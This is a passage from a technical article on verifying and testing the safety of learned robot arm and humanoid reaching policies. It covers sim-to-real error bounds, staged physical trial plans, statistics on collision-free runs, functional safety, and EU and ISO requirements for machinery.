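A learned policy might command faster or more abrupt movements than a person, which would increase the disturbance. Lee and colleagues leave combining the filter with reinforcement learning to future work. Their robot also needed QR markers to locate the box.

### Training across many simulated robots

During training, domain randomisation prepares a policy for the sim-to-real gap. The simulator draws quantities such as mass, friction, delay and sensor error at random from chosen ranges, so the policy has to work across many versions of the robot and its surroundings. Miller and colleagues varied the simulated person's mass between 11 and 33 kg, along with the starting positions. In another experiment, they applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the person's chest in about one time step out of ten. The robot learned to hold the person closer and more securely, although none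 of the rewards were specifically for this.

Varying the simulation settings during training can make a policy much more robust, but it doesn't prove a limit on collisions, because training improves the average result over the chosen ranges. Suppose the simulated delay varies evenly between 20 and 60 milliseconds, and the policy hits the obstacle whenever the delay exceeds 58 milliseconds but never at shorter delays. It then collides in 5% of simulated reaches, but a physical arm with a constant delay of 59 milliseconds would collide every time.

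The ranges may also omit an important difference between simulation and reality. Varying the starting position of AIREC's simulated wheelchair would not prepare the policy for a real wheelchair tipping. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes methods that run the policy on the physical robot and use the results to adjust the simulator's ranges. This should make the simulator more realistic, but training still covers only a sample of the possible conditions. Miller and colleagues themselves write that a typical neural-network policy comes with no certificate that a small change in state won't produce an unsafe action.

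### Restoring a bound with measurements

Engineers can restore a bound by measuring how far the physical robot deviates from its model, then requiring the robot to stay safe under every error up to that size. If the hand's velocity error never exceeds 0.1 m/s, enlarging the padded disc in the filter from 0.20 to 0.245 m keeps the hand at least 0.20 m from the obstacle's centre. This gives the same protection as ε = 4 in the earlier table and leaves the target just within reach. The input-to-state method remains useful when engineers don't know the largest error in advance.

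The largest error in a set of measurements may not be the largest possible one. Conformal prediction, the statistical method used earlier for image-based controllers, replaces the absolute limit with one that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record 99 physical reaches and note the largest velocity error in each. There is then at least a 95% probability that the largest error in a new reach will not exceed the 95th smallest of these values. If this value is 0.08 m/s, the disc needs a radius of 0.237 m. The guarantee holds only under the recorded conditions, so engineers have to repeat the measurements after changing the policy or the gripper.

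*Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) applies this method to robots that handle deformable objects. On hardware, the researchers compare each observation the model predicts with the perception system's actual output. They use the differences to calculate a "tube", a range of states that contains the whole motion with a chosen probability. The tube must stay inside the safe set, which the software first shrinks by a further margin for perception error.

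The further allowance matters because comparing predictions with observations cannot detect a constant camera error. If the camera places everything 3 cm too far left, the predicted and observed positions can agree even though the hand is 3 cm closer to a person than the software calculates. Engineers need an independent measurement to find this error, such as touching a known point with the robot's hand.

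Physical tests can also show that a safety limit held only in simulation. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a safety method in 30 flights of a small quadcopter. A statistical warning score stayed below its cutoff in simulation but occasionally crossed it in flight. The researchers suggest that errors in low-level flight control or in estimating the quadcopter's position may be responsible.

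For a Markov chain, engineers can replace each uncertain probability with an interval. The model checker then assumes the worst values in those intervals. Suppose the collision probability is between 0.08 and 0.2 on the close path and between 0.0037 and 0.0066 on the wide path. The policy that takes the close path in 5% of reaches now has a worst-case collision probability of

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0066 = 0.0163

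To meet the limit of 0.01, the robot can take the close path in at most 1.7% of reaches. Intervals calculated only from simulated reaches account for sampling error but not the sim-to-real gap. Interval limits that also cover this gap have to come from physical trials or from justified assumptions about the robot.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several possible models, each with a proof for its controller. The software discards a model when the observed motion contradicts it, and the robot may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model. One version of the method chooses actions that help rule models out. The guarantee holds only if one of the original models is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining ones.

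In the two-link example, one model might assume the arm can brake at 5 m/s² and another at only 2.5 m/s². The robot starts with the larger padded radius of 0.225 m. If it measures braking at 5 m/s², it discards the 2.5 m/s² model and reduces the radius to 0.20 m. But if the hand later picks up a heavy jug and the arm can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the robot no longer has the model that fits. To keep the guarantee, the engineer has to include the weight of held objects in the models from the start.

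## Testing on the robot and meeting safety standards

Engineers can correct a model only for the errors they thought to measure. Trials on the physical robot can reveal other errors, but the first trials are the most dangerous because nobody yet knows how the robot will behave. A good test plan therefore starts under conditions where a collision would do no damage, then raises the speed in steps.

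### Soft obstacles and low speed first

The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. If 3 kg of arm moves as fast as the hand, it carries 0.015 joules at 0.1 m/s and 0.375 joules, 25 times as much, at 0.5 m/s. A slow arm also stops in a shorter distance. In the two-link example, the hand travels 0.6 cm while reacting and braking from 0.1 m/s, and 5 cm from 0.5 m/s. The first obstacle can be a foam cylinder, similar to the balloon that Pham and colleagues put in front of their arm. An overhead line can catch the humanoid if it loses its balance.

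Slow trials miss some problems. Tracking errors tend to grow with joint speed, and a slow reach hardly disturbs the robot's balance, so each higher speed needs its own trials. A plan for the example arm could look like this:

| Stage | Hand speed | Scene | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m/s | One foam obstacle in a fixed place | Wrong coordinates, a stop button that doesn't work |
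| 2 | 0.25, then 0.5 m/s | The same | Delay, weak braking, loss of balance |
| 3 | 0.5 m/s | A new random layout for every reach | Avoidance that works only in familiar scenes |
| 4 | 0.5 m/s | A motorised rail moves the obstacle during the reach | Slow or wrong reactions |
| 5 | 0.1, then 0.5 m/s | Deliberate faults | Stops and fallbacks that fail |

In the last stage, the team can cover a camera, shift the reported position of the obstacle by 3 cm, shut down the filter in the middle of a reach, or cut the power while the line holds the robot. They should write down the expected result of each fault before causing it. For example, if the hand is moving at 0.5 m/s, delaying every command by an extra 0.05 s should bring it at most 2.5 cm closer to a stationary obstacle. If it comes 6 cm closer, there is another fault besides the delay.

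A padded dummy can stand in for a person throughout testing. People should come within reach only when a separate protective function limits how much the arm can hurt them.

### What to record and when to halt

For every reach, the team should log the smallest distance between any part of the robot and any obstacle, every correction by the filter, every stop and its cause, and the force of any contact. They also need to record the layout, the object in the hand and the software version to be able to reproduce a failure.

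A separate system, such as motion-capture cameras, should measure the robot's distance from the dummy and the obstacles, because the robot's own log would repeat any error from its cameras. The dummy and the obstacles should have force sensors, as should the robot's wrist, because a wrist sensor can't detect a blow from the elbow.

These records are useful even when nothing collides. Two policies may both complete 300 reaches without contact, even though one always stayed at least 4 cm from obstacles and the other once came within 2 mm. A rise in filter corrections from 7% to 20% of commands in a week is also a warning, because somebody may have knocked a camera, for example.

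The team should halt the whole campaign, and not just the current reach, after any of these events:

- The robot touches something it was not supposed to touch, or exceeds the force limit for that stage.
- The robot comes closer to an obstacle than the model's worst case. In the earlier example with a velocity error of 0.1 m/s, the ordinary filter should keep the hand at least 0.156 m from the obstacle's centre. A measured distance of 0.14 m would mean that the error is larger than assumed, even though nothing collided.
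- The robot falls outside a planned fault test, or does not stop when told to.
- The filter misses a deadline, or the log has a gap.

If the team finds the cause of a single collision and changes the policy, the filter or the gripper, they have a different system, and the earlier reaches no longer count towards its collision rate.

### What a run without collisions proves

Suppose a policy collides with probability p in each reach, and the reaches are independent. The chance of n reaches without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is 0.0495. A policy that collides in 1% of reaches or more would therefore pass such a test less than 5% of the time, and 299 collision-free reaches support the claim "below 1%" at 95% confidence. In general, the upper bound after n collision-free reaches is

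p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. After one collision, the bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Reaches | Collisions | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

The team has to choose the number of reaches in advance. If they plan 299 but extend the test to 473 after one collision, hoping for no more, a policy with a true collision rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing at either 299 or 473, instead of 5%.

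The test also rejects many policies that meet the limit. In the earlier example, a policy that always takes the wide path has a collision rate of 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of completing 299 reaches without a collision. The repaired policy, at 0.975%, would pass about one time in 19. A policy with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. Designers who want to show that a policy meets the limit therefore have to aim for a collision rate well below it.

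If resetting the table takes 30 seconds after each three-second reach, 299 reaches take just under three hours and 2,995 take about 27. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take three million reaches, or more than three years of continuous testing.

### Why repeating one layout proves less

Suppose a policy always collides in 5% of table layouts and never in the others. A team tests it 30 times on each of ten random layouts and sees no collisions in 300 reaches. The calculation above would put the collision rate below 1%, but the team had a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of picking none of the bad layouts. If each of 299 reaches used a new random layout, that chance would be about two in ten million.

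The 30 reaches in one layout are nearly copies of each other, especially if engineers have switched off the random sampling of actions. If every reach in a layout must have the same outcome, the team has run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. In practice, sensor noise makes the outcomes differ a little. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of reaches per layout and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 reaches are worth about 19. A team with no collisions can't estimate ρ from its results, since all the outcomes are the same, so one reach per layout is the safer plan.

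The random layouts also have to resemble the places where the robot will work, including the lighting, the shapes of the cups and the clutter.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. If a policy collides in one layout out of 1,000, a run of 299 random reaches will miss the problem 74% of the time. A search finds such failures much faster. The team takes the reach with the smallest gap so far, moves the bottle 1 cm, repeats the reach and keeps the change if the gap shrinks. A simulator can do this thousands of times overnight, and the team can then test the worst layouts on the physical robot with foam obstacles.

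The search does not give a collision rate, because somebody chose the layouts for their difficulty. Ten collisions in 50 such layouts don't mean that the robot collides in 20% of all reaches. Counting collisions can leave a dangerous situation unnoticed when the average is low, as happened with the arm of Lee and colleagues. It makes sense to search first, fix the failures found, and then count collisions on new random layouts. The team should keep the layouts that caused failures and test the robot on them again after every later change.

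### What a safety engineer asks of a protective function

After 2,995 collision-free reaches, the true collision rate may still be almost 0.1%. At that rate, a robot making one reach a minute would collide about once every 17 hours. Safety engineers therefore add a protective function, a part of the control system used only to prevent harm, for example by slowing the arm when a scanner detects a person. Functional safety is the discipline of making sure that such a function works when needed.

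The EU's Machinery Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) requires the manufacturer to start with a risk assessment. The manufacturer defines the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how severe and how probable each injury is. In the cup example, foreseeable misuse might include a child grabbing at the robot's hand, and one hazard is that the hand pins the child's fingers to the table. The manufacturer must then reduce the risk first by design, such as a lighter arm with weaker motors, then by protective measures, such as a software filter, and only then by warning the user in the manual.

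Next, the engineer rates the function's reliability using ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, which has performance levels from a to e. At level d, the function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Confirming that by testing would take about three million hours, or 340 years, without a failure, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the components, the number of backup channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect.

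A reliable safety function can protect people from a fairly unreliable policy. Suppose the policy would send the arm into a person every 17 hours without the function. Suppose also that the function fails once in a million hours and each fault goes unnoticed for 100 hours, so it is out of order one ten-thousandth of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the arm hits the person about once in 170,000 hours, or 19 years of continuous work.

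The engineer also has to know what happens when the function fails. Under the Machinery Regulation, the loss of any component of a protective device must prevent the machine from starting or stop its moving parts. If a scanner's cable breaks, the arm therefore has to stop. A neural network with a blocked camera, however, may keep running and output a wrong command.

Engineers therefore usually pair a learned policy with a simpler certified function that can override it. A rule such as "brake if a person is closer than 0.236 m", the distance from the earlier UR10e example, makes only one comparison, so engineers can test every outcome. No such calculation exists for a large network, whose mistakes depend on its inputs and not on worn-out parts. Engineers can also retrain the policy without changing the function, although a faster policy or a new gripper may require a larger distance. The drawback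 is that the arm will often brake for people it could have avoided.

Mantis Robotics (2026) describes this kind of protection on an industrial arm, the MR-1, which detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. The company announced that the certification body SGS Fimko had certified the arm and that all its safety features meet level d. It presents the technology as a foundation for safe humanoids, but the MR-1 stands on a fixed base. On a humanoid that may fall when it stops, the protective function has to include the balance controller, which is often a learned policy, so the simple function no longer works independently of the complicated one.

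### What EU law requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Products that manufacturers placed on the market before that date under the old rules can stay on sale. The new law contains no distances or speeds for arms, but several of its requirements bear directly on reaching:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Moving parts | Design must prevent dangerous contact. Where a risk remains, the machine needs guards or protective devices suited to people who share its space or interact with it. |
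| Machines that change their own behaviour | The control system must keep them within a defined "task and movement space". |
| Learning | No change to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, may create a hazard. |
| Emergency stop | It must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and may trigger protective movements. |
| Power failure | It must not create a hazard, and neither moving parts nor held objects may fall. |
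| Stability | The machine must be stable enough not to fall over. |

The "task and movement space" resembles a safe set, and an engineer could enforce it with a barrier-function filter. Under the rule on learning, each newly learned policy would need a check like the one Pathak and colleagues proposed for home robots.

The requirements on power failure and stability will be the hardest for a walking humanoid to meet. The emergency-stop rule allows a controlled crouch, but a robot with a dead battery cannot crouch. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the law requires the design to come as close to it as possible. The manufacturer would have to justify how close is close enough for a 35 kg robot beside a person.

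One rule for protective devices requires that people cannot reach parts while those parts are moving. Read by itself, it would forbid a robot from handing someone a cup. The rule on moving parts expressly allows for interaction, so the two rules presumably have to be read together.

The law treats learned protective functions more strictly than learned policies. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need assessment by an independent body, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), concludes that any machinery using machine learning for a safety function needs this assessment. That reading is broader than the wording of the law, because a network fixed after training arguably does not evolve. A manufacturer selling a learned filter as a protective function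 should establish early whether it needs the assessment. If the network only proposes movements and a conventional function provides the protection, this category should not apply.

The EU's AI Act would have added separate duties for high-risk AI in machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves those duties into the Machinery Regulation, through a further legal act due by 2 August 2028. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, that act must carry over the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including record-keeping, human oversight and incident reporting.

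In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that machinery has no equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime, and that voluntary standards cannot replace such duties. The immediate loss is smaller than this suggests, because the AI Act's own duties for such products would also have started in August 2028. The confederation's concern that the new act might leave something out or arrive late is more convincing.

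### Standards for arms, for balance and for homes

Manufacturers usually show that they meet the law by following harmonised standards, which the European Commission has formally recognised for that purpose. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises that until such standards exist, manufacturers still have to assess risks by current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology. The closest standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO):

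| Standard | Robots it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft in June 2026 |

ISO 10218 is the most useful standard for arm motion. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports that the new edition makes functional safety requirements explicit, adds robot classes with their own test methods, and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that share a workspace with people. That specification covers separation distances and limits on contact force and pressure, so it is the natural starting point for a reaching test. It does not solve the problem of a robot that falls when its motors lose power.

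The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, addresses that problem. It covers robots that could become unstable without power, with any number of legs or arms. It deals with all significant hazards, which should include a blow from an arm, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes robots whose travel is controlled only by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person steers entirely by headset. A second part, on integrating such robots into particular applications, has yet to appear.

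Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the Association for Advancing Automation, told a conference that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). In January 2026, European standards bodies began a project to adopt it, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Even if the work stays on schedule, humanoids will operate under the new EU law for more than a year before the standard is published.

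ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for a robot that fetches cups in a home. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the new edition bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots and adds material on functional safety. It excludes industrial and medical use, so the same humanoid may need to meet one standard on a production line and another in a hotel. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) advises buyers to define where the robot will work, and with whom, before they talk to a manufacturer. It adds that no harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid.

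Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from China's industry ministry, open for comment until 23 September. The standards would be produced by 2028 and would cover industrial use, safety governance, and methods for testing and grading capabilities. Because the guideline only plans these standards, it does not yet set how far a robot's arm must stay from a person.

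The Machinery Regulation doesn't set an acceptable collision rate or a number of trials for a learned reaching policy, and the published scopes of the two ISO drafts mention neither. The manufacturer has to choose both in its own risk assessment. It also has to decide how a humanoid with its arm stretched over a table should stop when someone leans in, and test that stop on the robot.
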